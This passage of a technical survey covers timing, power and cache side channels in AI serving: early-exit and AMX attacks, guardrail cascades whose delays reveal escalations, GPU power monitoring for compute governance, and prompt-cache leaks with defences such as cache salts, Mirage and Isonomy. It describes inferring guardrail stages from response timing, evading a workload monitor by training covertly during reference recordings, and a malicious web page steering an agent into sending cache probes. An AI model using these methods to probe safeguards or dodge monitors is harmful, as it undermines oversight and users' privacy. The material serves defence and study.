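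Across ten properties, the attack reached an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best methods that used an unaltered model. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that have the property with the share of inputs with the property that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In a face recognition network, 96% of the attack's flags for white men were correct, and it found 79% of the pictures of white men. It did much worse at detecting two tissue types in breast biopsies, where fewer than half of its flags were correct. The altered models lost less than 1.3% accuracy on their official task, so a customer would probably not notice the change.

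Tian and colleagues tried making the exit decision partly random and simulated adding a random amount of dummy computation after the exit. Both defences weakened the attack but lost some of the speed gained from early exits. Delaying every answer until the last exit's usual time would hide the exit from a client, but it offers less protection here because the company that runs the machine may be able to see when the computation stops. Running every layer for every input stops the computation time from depending on the input, but then early exits save no time.

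### GATEBLEED

Even if both paths through a network take equally long, they can leave the hardware in different states. Kalyanapu and colleagues exploited this in Intel's AMX unit. To save power, the processor switches off idle parts of AMX in stages, a technique called power gating, and these parts take time to switch back on. A matrix multiplication takes about 50 cycles if AMX was just in use and up to 20,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds, after a longer pause. The researchers also found intermediate stages of about 600, 6,000 and 9,000 cycles.

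The attacker runs a program on the same processor core as the model. After the model processes an input, the program times one AMX multiplication of its own. If the multiplication is fast, the model used AMX recently. The attacker needs no special privileges and doesn't have to see the model's answer or measure its response time.

Kalyanapu and colleagues first tested a six-layer network for handwritten digits that could exit after its second layer. The early and full paths took essentially the same time, so response time would not have revealed which path ran. But over 20,000 trials on an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+, the attack identified the path with 99.72% accuracy, an advantage of about 0.99. The signal weakened when the exit skipped fewer layers.

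They then tried to tell whether a particular example had been part of a model's training data. If the data came from patients' records, a positive answer could reveal that someone was a patient. The test used a 24-layer Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that could exit after layer 12. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training, so those examples exit early more often. The attack recognized 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, giving an accuracy of 81% and an advantage of 0.62.

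The same method can reveal routing in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a model with two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with fewer. The attack always identified which expert was used when they differed by at least eight layers. When they differed by two, it was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Language models usually have experts of equal size, so this attack should reveal much less about them. Running every expert for every token would stop the time from depending on routing, but a model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts would take up to eight times as long.

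These attacks threaten an AI service only if the attacker shares a core with the model and can make it run. A provider can prevent this by not letting different customers share cores. The test models were small, and a language model without early exits would not reveal training membership in this way. Large services mostly run their models on GPUs, which the experiments did not cover.

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers against the most serious variants. Keeping AMX fully powered removes the timing difference but uses up to 12% more power, while keeping it in the deepest power state makes programs 35% slower. Kalyanapu and colleagues prefer to have the operating system reset AMX whenever the core switches to another program. This slows programs and raises power use by less than 2% at fewer than ten switches a second, but at 1,000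 switches a second programs run about 30% slower.

### Power and electromagnetic leakage

Code with equal running times can still leak information through power draw or electromagnetic emissions, as Alhalawani and colleagues' attack on the Raspberry Pi showed. In constant-time code, a mask of all ones and a mask of all zeros take the same number of cycles but set different bits, so a probe near the chip may be able to distinguish them.

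As a precaution, Tyvodar and colleagues padded ReLU mainly with arithmetic, because a long run of empty instructions could itself stand out, but they did not study power and electromagnetic leakage in depth. The defences they cite from other work include shuffling the order of multiplications and generating electrical noise. Like random delays, these increase the number of measurements an attacker needs but do not remove the signal.

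Power draw also reveals what kind of work a data-centre GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of an Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, they could tell with 97% accuracy whether the GPU was training a model, running one or doing something else, even for models their classifier had not seen before.

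This leak could help enforce agreements that limit AI training, because an inspector could use it to check whether a GPU does only the work its operator has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to one H200, recorded the current during normal work, and then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among requests to a small language model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An operator could defeat the monitor by secretly training during the reference recordings. Adding 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold hid one kind of training completely.

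Power draw is a weaker guide to how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs that, in the worst case, power readings alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. That figure falls to 0.059 under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

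## Guardrail decisions and the timing of responses

Many guardrails have the same weakness as early-exit networks, because they take longer on doubtful cases than on clear ones. The slowest messages are therefore often the ones that looked suspicious, and they can take hundreds of milliseconds or even seconds longer than the others.

### Where the checks sit

The simplest arrangement has one check before the model and one after it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this order for Amazon's model-hosting service. The model answers only if the prompt passes, and a preset message replaces any answer that the output check rejects. The refusal therefore comes after a single check if the prompt is rejected, but only after the model has written its answer if the answer is rejected.

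If several prompt checks run one after another and stop as soon as one rejects the prompt, the time to a refusal also reveals which check rejected it. Running the checks in parallel and waiting for all of them to finish removes this difference, because the total time is always that of the slowest check. *The Refusal Latency Tax*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends parallel checks for their speed and estimates that they cut the delay before the model runs by 60 to 70%.

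A service can also start the model and the prompt check at the same time and hold back the first token until the check finishes. An approved request is then delayed only if the check finishes after the first token is ready. The service wastes some computation on prompts it rejects, and it must not let an AI agent call any tools before the check finishes.

Checking the answer is harder, because users expect to read it while the model is still writing. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that if a guard is built to judge complete answers, the service must either hold back the text until the guard has finished or show it unchecked and risk exposing the user to something harmful. Many services compromise by checking the answer in chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each chunk until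 the scan is complete, and an alternative asynchronous mode. The example in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* uses chunks of 200 tokens and has an option to show text before checking it. If each chunk must be checked before it is shown and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the user waits two seconds for the first chunk to fill.

If a service holds each chunk of text until the guardrail has checked it, a slow check causes a longer gap in the stream. Sending the text before the check finishes removes these gaps, but the stream still stops when the guardrail flags the text.

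Large providers combine these arrangements with cascades. *Exstill* (2026), a report by the designers of a planned AI chip, compares the systems that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described. In all three, a check that uses little compute screens everything, and a stronger one evaluates what the first passes on. OpenAI's system for biological risks, for example, uses a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the response.

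Anthropic's guardrail starts with a linear probe, a classifier that reads internal values the main model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

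*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind cascade designed to detect help with cyberattacks. A probe allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest, about 8%, to a language model. In tests, the cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

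In Anthropic's system, a delay would mean that the probe had flagged the exchange as suspicious, whereas in Google's it would mean that the probe's result was inconclusive, because that probe classifies blatant cases as quickly as harmless ones. In either system, users experience a delay only if the service withholds text while the stronger check runs.

The width of the uncertain band affects both speed and secrecy. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a cascade that escalates any text whose score lies within a set margin of the threshold, which was 0.15 for toxic language. A margin of 0.05 escalated only scores from 0.10 to 0.20. Widening the margin to 0.15 escalated scores from 0 to 0.30, which covered most of the samples, and raised the average time from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. A wide band makes a delay less revealing because many ordinary messages are delayed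 too, but it also gives up much of the saving the operator built the cascade to achieve.

### Guards that write and guards that classify

Even a single guard's running time can depend on its verdict. A classifier scores the text in one pass. Other guards are language models that generate their verdict as text, and some generate their reasoning first.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed a reasoning guard and a one-pass guard on the same graphics card. The reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds. The one-pass guard, Na's own ResponseGuard, took 67.6 milliseconds. The table lists these times with others from 2026 papers. Because hardware and inputs differ between sources, only three pairs are directly comparable: the two Prompt Guard models, the two models that write a 14-token verdict, and the two guards that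 Na timed.

| Guard | How it decides | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming guards tested by Kavumba and colleagues | one score per new token | 2.4–9.5 ms |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | one pass | 19.3 ms |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | one pass | 92.4 ms |
| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | writes a 14-token verdict | 26.8 ms |
| Model with 4 billion parameters | writes a 14-token verdict | 39.0 ms |
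| ResponseGuard, 2 billion parameters | one pass | 67.6 ms |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion parameters | writes about 238 tokens | 10,120 ms |

The reasoning guard takes about 42 milliseconds per token, and the length of its reasoning depends on what the message contains. If it writes 20 more tokens about one message than about another, the verdict takes 0.85 seconds longer. A one-pass guard also takes longer on longer texts, and an image added 88 milliseconds in Na's measurements, but the sender already knows the message's length and whether it includes an image. The number of calculations a one-pass guard performs does not depend on how difficult the message is to judge.

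A short written verdict can also leak through its timing. *Exstill* gives the usual length as 10 to 15 tokens, which take 19 to 29 milliseconds at the smaller model's measured speed of about 523 tokens a second. If "safe" takes fewer tokens than "unsafe" followed by a category, the time depends on the verdict. The operator can avoid this by making every verdict the same length or by reading a score from a single pass.

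In Na's tests, the guard lost little accuracy without written reasoning. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the one-pass guard scored 77.3 for detecting harmful responses and the reasoning guard 76.6. For harmful prompts, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because it did better on images. Longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct, and when the guard reasoned about the same text again, it changed only 2.5% of its verdicts. Na tested only one reasoning guard and its faster variant, so other guards may gain more from reasoning. For checking responses, at least, an operator may be able to remove this source of variable timing and make the guard faster by dropping the reasoning.

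A fast guard can also check an answer without slowing it down. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed needed between 24% and 97% of the time that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes to write one token. The verdict on each token is therefore ready before the next token is, and the answer streams at its usual pace until the guard stops it. Na's guard instead runs after each sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they ended, typically 7% of the way in, but at that setting it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

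### What timing adds to a visible refusal

A refusal shows the user that the service blocked something. Its timing can also show which stage blocked it, because a prompt check, a stronger second check and an output check finish at different times. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) reports that response times revealed the filter structure of a deployed image generator.

How much someone can learn from response timing depends on what they can already see. A developer who uses Microsoft's service receives the filter's results with each response, including a severity level, so timing adds little. The patient using the hospital's assistant sees only what the hospital chooses to display, so the same timing could reveal something new.

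Timing reveals most when the system does not refuse, because if a second check delays the answer, the delay is the only sign that the check ran. Cunningham and colleagues ran their cascade on a month of real Claude traffic in a shadow deployment, which scored the exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges would therefore have received an ordinary answer.

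When a model refuses a request, some services reword it and try again, showing the user only the final answer. According to an estimate on tianpan.co, this takes about three times as long as a normal answer.

Providers have reason to hide escalations from their own customers, because a delay shows how close a message came to being blocked. The patient has more to fear from someone on the network. Suppose the patient mentions suicidal thoughts, and a self-harm guardrail sends the message to a second check before the assistant gives a supportive answer. An observer on the café's Wi-Fi cannot read the message or the answer but can see that the answer started late.

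One late answer is weak evidence that a guardrail escalated a message. Suppose the guardrail escalates 5% of messages, escalation adds 400 milliseconds, and response times otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. An observer who suspects every answer slower than the midpoint between the two average response times will catch 84% of escalated messages and wrongly suspect 16% of the others. Because the others are 19 times as common, only about 22% of the suspected messages were escalated. But people often send several messages about the same thing. If the guardrail escalates either all of a conversation's messages or none, three late answers in a row raise the probability of escalation from 5% to 89%.

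### The price of hiding an escalation

Consider a cascade whose first check takes 30 milliseconds. It sends 5% of requests to a second check, which takes another 400. The average is

30 + 0.05 × 400 = 50 milliseconds,

although no request takes 50 milliseconds. It takes either 30 or 430.

The simplest remedy is to hold every verdict until 430 milliseconds have passed. This hides the escalation from anyone who times the response, but 95% of requests wait 400 milliseconds longer. The average added delay across all requests is 380 milliseconds.

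Alternatively, the service can run both checks on every request while the model generates its answer. If the model takes 600 milliseconds to produce its first token, the checks finish first and add no delay. However, the second check now runs on all requests instead of one in 20, which raises the total time spent on checks for 1,000 requests from 50 seconds to 430.

A less wasteful option is to keep the cascade, run it in parallel with the model, and release nothing before 430 milliseconds. The table shows when the first token of an approved answer appears in each case.

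| Arrangement | Not escalated | Escalated | Second-check workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, then model | 630 ms | 1,030 ms | 1 |
| Cascade held to 430 ms, then model | 1,030 ms | 1,030 ms | 1 |
| Both checks on everyone, beside the model | 600 ms | 600 ms | 20 |
| Cascade beside the model, nothing released before 430 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms | 1 |

The last arrangement is as fast as the third and needs no extra checks. The minimum of 430 milliseconds matters when the model is unusually quick, for example when it reuses a stored prompt. Without the minimum, an answer ready after 200 milliseconds would go out at once if the first check had cleared it, but would otherwise wait for the second check. The service should hold refusals until the same moment as approved answers, or at least until 430 milliseconds, so that their timing doesn't reveal which check triggered them.

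Running both checks on every message still has the advantage that the amount of work no longer depends on the message. This matters if the observer can monitor the machine, or if escalations slow down other customers' requests. In Anthropic's production cascade, where the second classifier accounts for nearly all the cost, running both checks every time would make the guardrail roughly 18 times as expensive. In an earlier version without the probe, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total would only triple. Few operators are likely to pay even that when delaying the answer protects against observers who see only the response.

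The same method works for streamed answers. If checking a chunk takes either 30 or 430 milliseconds, the service can release every chunk 430 milliseconds after the model generates it. The checks run while the model generates the next chunk, so the delays don't add up and the whole answer arrives just 430 milliseconds later. This hides how long each check takes, but not variations in the model's generation speed.

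### When a deadline fails

Real checks don't take exactly 400 milliseconds. Suppose the operator schedules every response for release at 500 milliseconds, but 1% of escalated requests aren't ready by then. That is one in every 2,000 requests overall. If the service releases those responses late, an observer can tell that the requests were escalated, because all other responses are ready in time.

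Refusing these requests at the deadline would keep the timing constant, but most of them are harmless. A service that refuses 0.05% of its traffic, as in the trial by Cunningham and colleagues, would then refuse about twice as much. Letting them through unchecked would keep the timing constant too, but any harmful requests among them would get through. For most services, the least harmful choice is to set a generous deadline and accept a few late answers.

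The operator should calculate the deadline from only the slow requests, those escalated to the second check. Engineers often plan for the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of all requests finish. In this cascade, that would cover the 95% that skip the second check and almost none of the others. Even the 97th percentile of all requests would leave about 60% of the escalated ones late. *Mirage* (2026) uses only the slow cases for prompt caches, where it delays cache hits to resemble misses. It takes the 97th percentile of miss times and adds a safety margin. Varying both settings within the tested range changed the delay but did not reopen the leak.

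### Time slots

A single deadline is impractical when some checks take far longer than others. If one request in a thousand needs a reasoning guard for 10 seconds, every request would have to wait 10 seconds. The service can instead release answers only at fixed times, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after the request. An answer that is ready after 1.3 seconds is then released at 2 seconds. Answers that are ready after the first half-second take at most twice as long as they would have without the delay.

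If the system can send a response at only k possible moments, an observer can distinguish at most k outcomes from its timing. Each response's timing therefore reveals at most log₂ k bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With six possible moments, the limit is 2.6 bits per response, however precise the observer's clock is. The limit applies to each response separately, so 100 responses could reveal up to 258 bits.

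A timing leak of only a few bits can still be unsafe. Two response slots, at 30 and 430 milliseconds, leak at most one bit per response, but that is enough to reveal whether the second check ran. The average leak is only 0.29 bits per response because most requests are not escalated and observers already expect a quick response. Each slow response still reveals that its request was escalated. The position of the slots therefore matters more than their number. Placing the first slot at 500 milliseconds hides the difference, because the cascade finishes by then whether or not the second check runs.

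### Predictive mitigation

Fixed time slots leak a little information with every response. The mitigator of Askarov and colleagues instead predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time. While the predictions hold, an observer who knows the schedule learns nothing from the timing. If an output is not ready on time, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, and only these switches leak information.

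A simple version doubles the interval after every miss. Suppose a busy service starts by releasing one verdict every 0.1 seconds. Each miss uses up at least one interval, and the intervals double, so there is time for at most 19 misses in a day. Each miss can occur at one of at most 864,000 moments, the number of tenths of a second in a day. Counting "never" as one more possibility, the day's releases can follow at most 864,001¹⁹ different timetables, which corresponds to

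19 × log₂ 864,001 ≈ 375 bits.

With two slots per response and the same number of responses, the limit would be 864,000 bits. The limit for the doubling scheme also grows slowly, roughly as the square of the logarithm of the running time, and is about 530 bits after ten days.

This guarantee can slow the service severely: after ten misses, it releases one verdict every 102 seconds. In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers adapt the method to servers that answer requests. The predictions can use any public information, such as a request's type and arrival time, so the server can have a separate schedule for each type. A penalty policy determines whether a miss on one type also slows down the others. Slowing down every type leaks less information but reduces performance more.

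In the cascade above, predictive mitigation would soon become a fixed deadline. An initial prediction of 30 milliseconds reaches 480 after four doublings, which is long enough for both checks. The method is most useful when the operator doesn't know the worst case in advance or when it changes. But it only limits the total leakage across all users, so it doesn't protect a patient whose message causes one of the few missed predictions.

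### Why random delay is weak

Random delay seems simpler, since the operator doesn't need to know how long the checks take. Suppose the service adds a delay between 0 and 2 seconds to every response, with all values equally likely. A uniform delay of this width has a standard deviation of 2/√12, or about 0.58 seconds. By the sample-size formula in the first section, the number of measurements needed to detect the 400-millisecond difference is

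21.6 × (0.58/0.4)² ≈ 45 per case.

The formula compares only averages, but an observer can learn more from the delay's sharp limits. A response takes between 30 and 2,030 milliseconds without escalation, and between 430 and 2,430 with it. A single response below 430 or above 2,030 milliseconds therefore shows whether escalation occurred. This happens 20% of the time in either case, so about 11 measurements of the same request are enough to be right 95% of the time.

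Random delay helps against an observer who sees each message only once. If there is no other noise, it reduces the observer's advantage from nearly 1 to 0.2. But it adds a second to the average response, whereas holding every response until 430 milliseconds adds 380 milliseconds on average and removes the timing difference completely. Raising the number of measurements an observer needs from 45 to a million would require random delays of up to about five minutes.

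### Refusals that look alike

Equal timing achieves little if the response itself reveals what the guardrail did. According to *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*, a study guide, a blocked prompt on Microsoft's service produces an error with HTTP status code 400, while a blocked answer has the label `content_filter` in the field for the reason the answer ended. These signals help developers handle the two cases differently, but a service that passes the signals on to its users reveals whether the prompt or the answer was blocked.

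Bills can also reveal whether a guardrail blocked the prompt or the answer. When a guardrail blocks the prompt, AWS charges only for the guardrail, but when it blocks the answer, AWS charges for the model too. Reported token counts can reveal the same thing. An example in Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* shows a blocked reply with zero input and output tokens, although it is marked as billed. If a service reported zero tokens for a blocked prompt and the true count for a blocked answer, users could tell the two apart without timing the response.

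A provider that wants to hide which stage refused a request must therefore use the same message, status code and usage figures for every refusal. It could charge a flat price for refused requests or show only monthly totals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives similar advice for AI agents that handle untrusted data, because an error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition leaks one bit each time the program runs. The paper recommends returning success and failure in the same structured form, with the same timing, and making tool calls in a fixed order and at a fixed pace.

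Uniform refusals still leak some information. If a refusal arrives after the user has read part of an answer, the user can tell that it came from the output check. To hide this, the service would have to hold back every answer until it was complete. A network observer can also recognise a standard refusal by its length unless the service pads its packets.

All this conflicts with the pressure to answer quickly. The site tianpan.co suggests that a guardrail that adds more than 80 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time is over-engineered. Holding verdicts for 430 milliseconds before the model starts would add more than five times that limit. Running the cascade in parallel with the model largely avoids the conflict as long as the model is slower than the checks, but faster models will make the added delay more noticeable.

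Hiding escalations also conflicts with openness. The same blog post argues that users deserve to know why they are waiting, and proposes an indicator that changes when a request goes through a deeper safety review. This would be considerate to someone who has waited eight seconds, but it would reveal every escalation to the user. If the indicator caused an extra packet, it could also reveal the escalation to a network observer.

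Users should still learn that the service blocked their request. A patient who receives a vague technical error may keep trying or conclude that the hospital is ignoring them. One standard message, such as "A safety check stopped this request", is truthful and does not reveal which stage blocked the request. It can also include a way to appeal and, for a medical service, a telephone number. Developers need more detail to correct false alarms, and the provider can put this in a log that becomes available some time later and that only the account holder can open. Network observers can't read the log, but a customer studying the guardrail could. The provider therefore has to decide how much detail honest developers need.

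## Prompt caches shared between users

A guardrail's delay concerns the sender's own message, but the faster start from a prefix cache can reveal what somebody else has sent.

### What a cache hit saves

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. For each token, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again whenever it processes a later token. In a chat model, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore have the same keys and values until they diverge, so the service can store and reuse these numbers instead of recomputing them.

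The serving software vLLM stores them in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash H of the block's tokens and the previous block's label:

h₀ = H(block 0), h₁ = H(h₀, block 1), h₂ = H(h₁, block 2), and so on.

Changing one word changes the label of its block and every later block, so a lookup finds only an unbroken match from the start of the prompt. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that nothing in these labels identifies the sender. Unless the operator adds a restriction, one customer's request can match blocks computed for another customer.

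In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured a saving of 68 milliseconds for 1,024 cached tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096 on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor. That is roughly one millisecond per block, and the first token of the answer arrives earlier by about the same amount. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the timing gap grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster processors. On a busy server, waiting times can vary enough to hide the gap.

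### One guess, one answer

A client that times a request learns only whether somebody recently sent the exact text it guessed, not who sent it. That can still be sensitive. An employer with a copy of a doctor's letter could check whether anyone had pasted it into an assistant. A cache hit on an application's published instructions shows that the application is in use, so repeated checks could reveal when people use it.

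Reconstructing an unknown prompt is much harder. An attacker would have to test many possible continuations, and one wrong token ends the match. Each test also puts the guess into the cache, so a later fast start may come from the attacker's own request. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, could not reliably detect a single additional cached token and did not manage to extract prompts in a practical way. They expected prompts that follow a known template with a few blanks to be more exposed. When Pennas and colleagues hid the private details in real prompts, a small language model filled them in correctly in up to 52.5% of cases.

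Someone who knew the hospital's standing instructions and shared the cache could test whether any patient had asked a particular question. But a 30-token question completes at most two blocks, which saves about two milliseconds. A pasted letter of 1,000 tokens is much easier to detect because it saves more than 60 milliseconds.

### The first attacks and the response

In 2024, groups led by Linke Song and Xinyao Zheng described the first attacks on prompt caches, carried out mostly in controlled environments. Song's group extracted prompts in a simulation without network delay. Gu and colleagues note that this attack needed more than 200 measurements per token on average and a way to clear the cache between measurements, so they considered it an unlikely threat to real services.

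In September and October 2024, they ran their own audit of 17 commercial APIs, using only their own accounts and prompts of 5,000 random letters. For each API, they compared 250 response times for prompts whose opening they had just sent with 250 for entirely new prompts. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which equals the advantage of an observer who tells the two kinds of prompt apart using the best single time threshold. They counted caching as present only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests.

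The audit found caching at eight providers and cache sharing between unrelated customers at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within an organization, as their documentation stated. The audit could also miss caching. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits, but the response times showed no difference.

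The timing also revealed that later tokens do not affect earlier ones in OpenAI's embedding model, which OpenAI had not published. Prompts with the same opening but different endings produced cache hits, which is possible only with that design. Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations.

In May 2025 vLLM's maintainers disclosed the same leak in their own software as CVE-2025-46570. According to OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), when prompts shared only their first eight tokens, a randomly chosen cache hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss 99% of the time. An L40S processes eight tokens in about half a millisecond, so the test machine probably had very little timing noise or was much slower. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists 0.9.0 as the fixed version.

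OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) gives the cache leak a severity score of 2.6 out of 10, while vLLM's leaky API key check scored 7.5. The cache leak is far easier to measure, but measuring it only confirms one guess, whereas a stolen key gives access to the account. The low score is reasonable for a typical chatbot but too low for a medical one.

vLLM's remedy is an optional cache salt, a string that the software includes in the hash of a prompt's first block. Since every label depends on the one before it, a different salt changes all of them, and only requests with the same salt can share. By default there is no salt, so upgrading does not close the leak until the operator also sets one.

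Commercial providers now share prompt caches only within some form of account. Pennas and colleagues list this as the organization for OpenAI, the subscription for Azure, the account for Amazon Bedrock and the project for Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic has narrowed sharing from the organization to the workspace, which is a subdivision of an organization.

### Why an account may be too wide

Separating prompt caches by account protects users against probes from other accounts, but not from within the same account. Sun and Xiao tested this with prompt openings of 7,168 tokens. Probes from other accounts detected nothing. For probes from the victim's own account, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's advantage was 0.263, compared with 0.285 without protection.

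This matters little if one person writes every request and reads every answer. But an AI agent sends requests that nobody reviews, and a malicious web page can make it send probes. Resellers send requests from unrelated people through one account, so the provider treats them all as one customer. Someone with a stolen key can test what its owner has been sending. In each case, someone who can get requests sent through the account can learn something about other people's prompts.

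The hospital could narrow the boundary by attaching a different salt for each patient. Sun and Xiao recommend this kind of arrangement in *Where the Savings Go*, because only the software that knows who the patients are can separate them. But patients then no longer share a stored copy of the hospital's instructions either. If the instructions are 4,096 tokens long, the provider uses about 300 milliseconds of processor time on them for each patient's first message, and again whenever the stored copy expires. Giving every request its own salt prevents all reuse.

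### Defences that let one probe through

Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which restricts sharing only after two users have sent the same opening. It records who created each cache entry. Suppose one user sends a standard template followed by John's letter, and another sends the template followed by a different letter. The system flags the last entry that the two prompts share. If a third user sends the template and correctly guesses John's letter, the system reuses the cached template but recomputes the letter, so the correct guess doesn't get a faster response. The first user can still reuse the whole prompt.

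These checks add 0.007 milliseconds per request and don't require deciding which text is private. SafeKV, an earlier design, classifies the text instead, and in the same tests it missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Compared with separate caches, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached text and reduced delays by up to 30%. The operator can also set it to lift the restriction while the server is so busy that hits and misses have similar timing.

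However, if the second customer is the attacker and guesses John's letter correctly, the system answers at full speed because it has not flagged anything yet. A secret in the first cache entry is also unprotected, because there is no earlier entry to flag. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and estimate that an attacker's first guess would be right for 3.24% of prompts on average, and that at most 1.35% of prompts have a secret in the first entry.

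*Mirage* limits the number of guesses. An attacker needs at least 18 yes-or-no answers to pick out one of 250,000 possible combinations of name and illness. *Mirage* therefore counts how many different continuations each user has tried after a given opening. Each new one adds 1 to a score, which decays by 0.5% per second. By default, the first continuation gets an answer at normal speed. A second in quick succession raises the score to almost 2, above the limit of 1, and the service then delays that user's answers for this opening until hits look like misses. If the user stops, the score takes about

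ln(1/2) / ln(0.995) ≈ 138 seconds

to fall from 2 to 1. The service delays the later tokens by the same amount as the first, since releasing them in a burst would reveal the delay.

In tests on a model with 14 billion parameters, *Mirage* reduced an attack's success rate at identifying the first token of a hidden detail from 92.4% to 0.2%. Even with 20 measurements per guess, a classifier's advantage was about 0.06. On a smaller model, an honest user's first request took 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 during a delay. A server with *Mirage* handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches, because it still used the shared cache for its own computation.

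The delay's effect depends on how the service identifies a user. If the provider treats the whole hospital as one user, two patients who ask different questions in quick succession are enough to trigger the delay for everyone there. If it treats each account as a separate user, an attacker with ten accounts gets ten undelayed guesses.

How much one undelayed guess matters depends on which attacker a design is meant to stop. CacheSolidarity and *Mirage* are mainly meant to stop an attacker who is searching for unknown text and whose first guess is usually wrong. Sun and Xiao also consider an attacker who already has the text, like the employer with the doctor's letter, and wants to know whether somebody has used it. This attacker can find out with one probe, and a second is nearly useless because the first has put the letter into the cache.

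On a cluster of two machines, the upper bound on a first probe's advantage was 0.262 with CacheSolidarity, compared with 0.302 on an unprotected system measured alongside it. In a replay of *Mirage*, the bound was 0.257. For later probes, it fell to 0.052 with CacheSolidarity and 0.029 with *Mirage*, both within measurement noise. Both defences therefore work as intended, but neither protects against an attacker who needs only one probe. For a medical service, that threat seems at least as realistic as an attacker reconstructing an unknown prompt.

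*Mirage* can also delay the first guess, but this also slows every honest first request after a sensitive opening. Sun and Xiao estimated that it would add 1.6 seconds to the average response in their cluster.

### Isonomy and the miss twin

Sun and Xiao's own design, Isonomy, keeps one cache for all customers but hides every hit on text that only other sharing groups have cached, including the first such hit. Each request forms its own sharing group unless the client names a group that several requests share.

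For each request, Isonomy defines a miss twin, which is the same request arriving at the same moment among the same other requests, but able to reuse only text that its own group has cached. When another group has cached matching text, the service reuses it to compute the answer sooner, but holds the first token until the twin's would have been ready. The service also bases the usage report and the bill on the twin, because a discount for cached tokens would reveal the cache hit.

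The twin never runs, so the service has to work out when it would have finished, which depends on the machine. A large service tends to send a request to a machine that already holds its opening, but without the hit, the request might have joined a different queue. Isonomy therefore chooses the twin's machine as if the hidden text were not in any cache. In one experiment, the researchers sent probes just as a second machine rejoined the cluster. Timing the twin on the machine that handled the hit gave an upper bound of 0.433, while timing it on the machine it would have used gave 0.074, within noise. *Mirage* bases its delay on the machine that handles the hit, so it has this weakness on clusters.

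Isonomy's prediction mode calculates how long the twin's work would take. The processor works in steps, each covering tokens from one or more requests. A step of N tokens takes about

d = a₀ + a₁N + a₂ Σ nᵢ(sᵢ + nᵢ/2).

The first term is a fixed time per step, and the second is proportional to the number of tokens processed. The third is the time spent relating each token to the ones before it. If the step processes nᵢ tokens of a request starting at position sᵢ, each has an average of sᵢ + nᵢ/2 tokens before it. The constants come from measurements, and the typical error is 2.2 to 2.4 milliseconds per step.

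Releasing hits exactly at the predicted time would expose these errors, so the service adds a random wait. Let F(r) be the share of genuine misses that are ready no later than r after the prediction. The service draws the wait so that it has ended by r with probability

G(r) = ε / (1 − F(r)),

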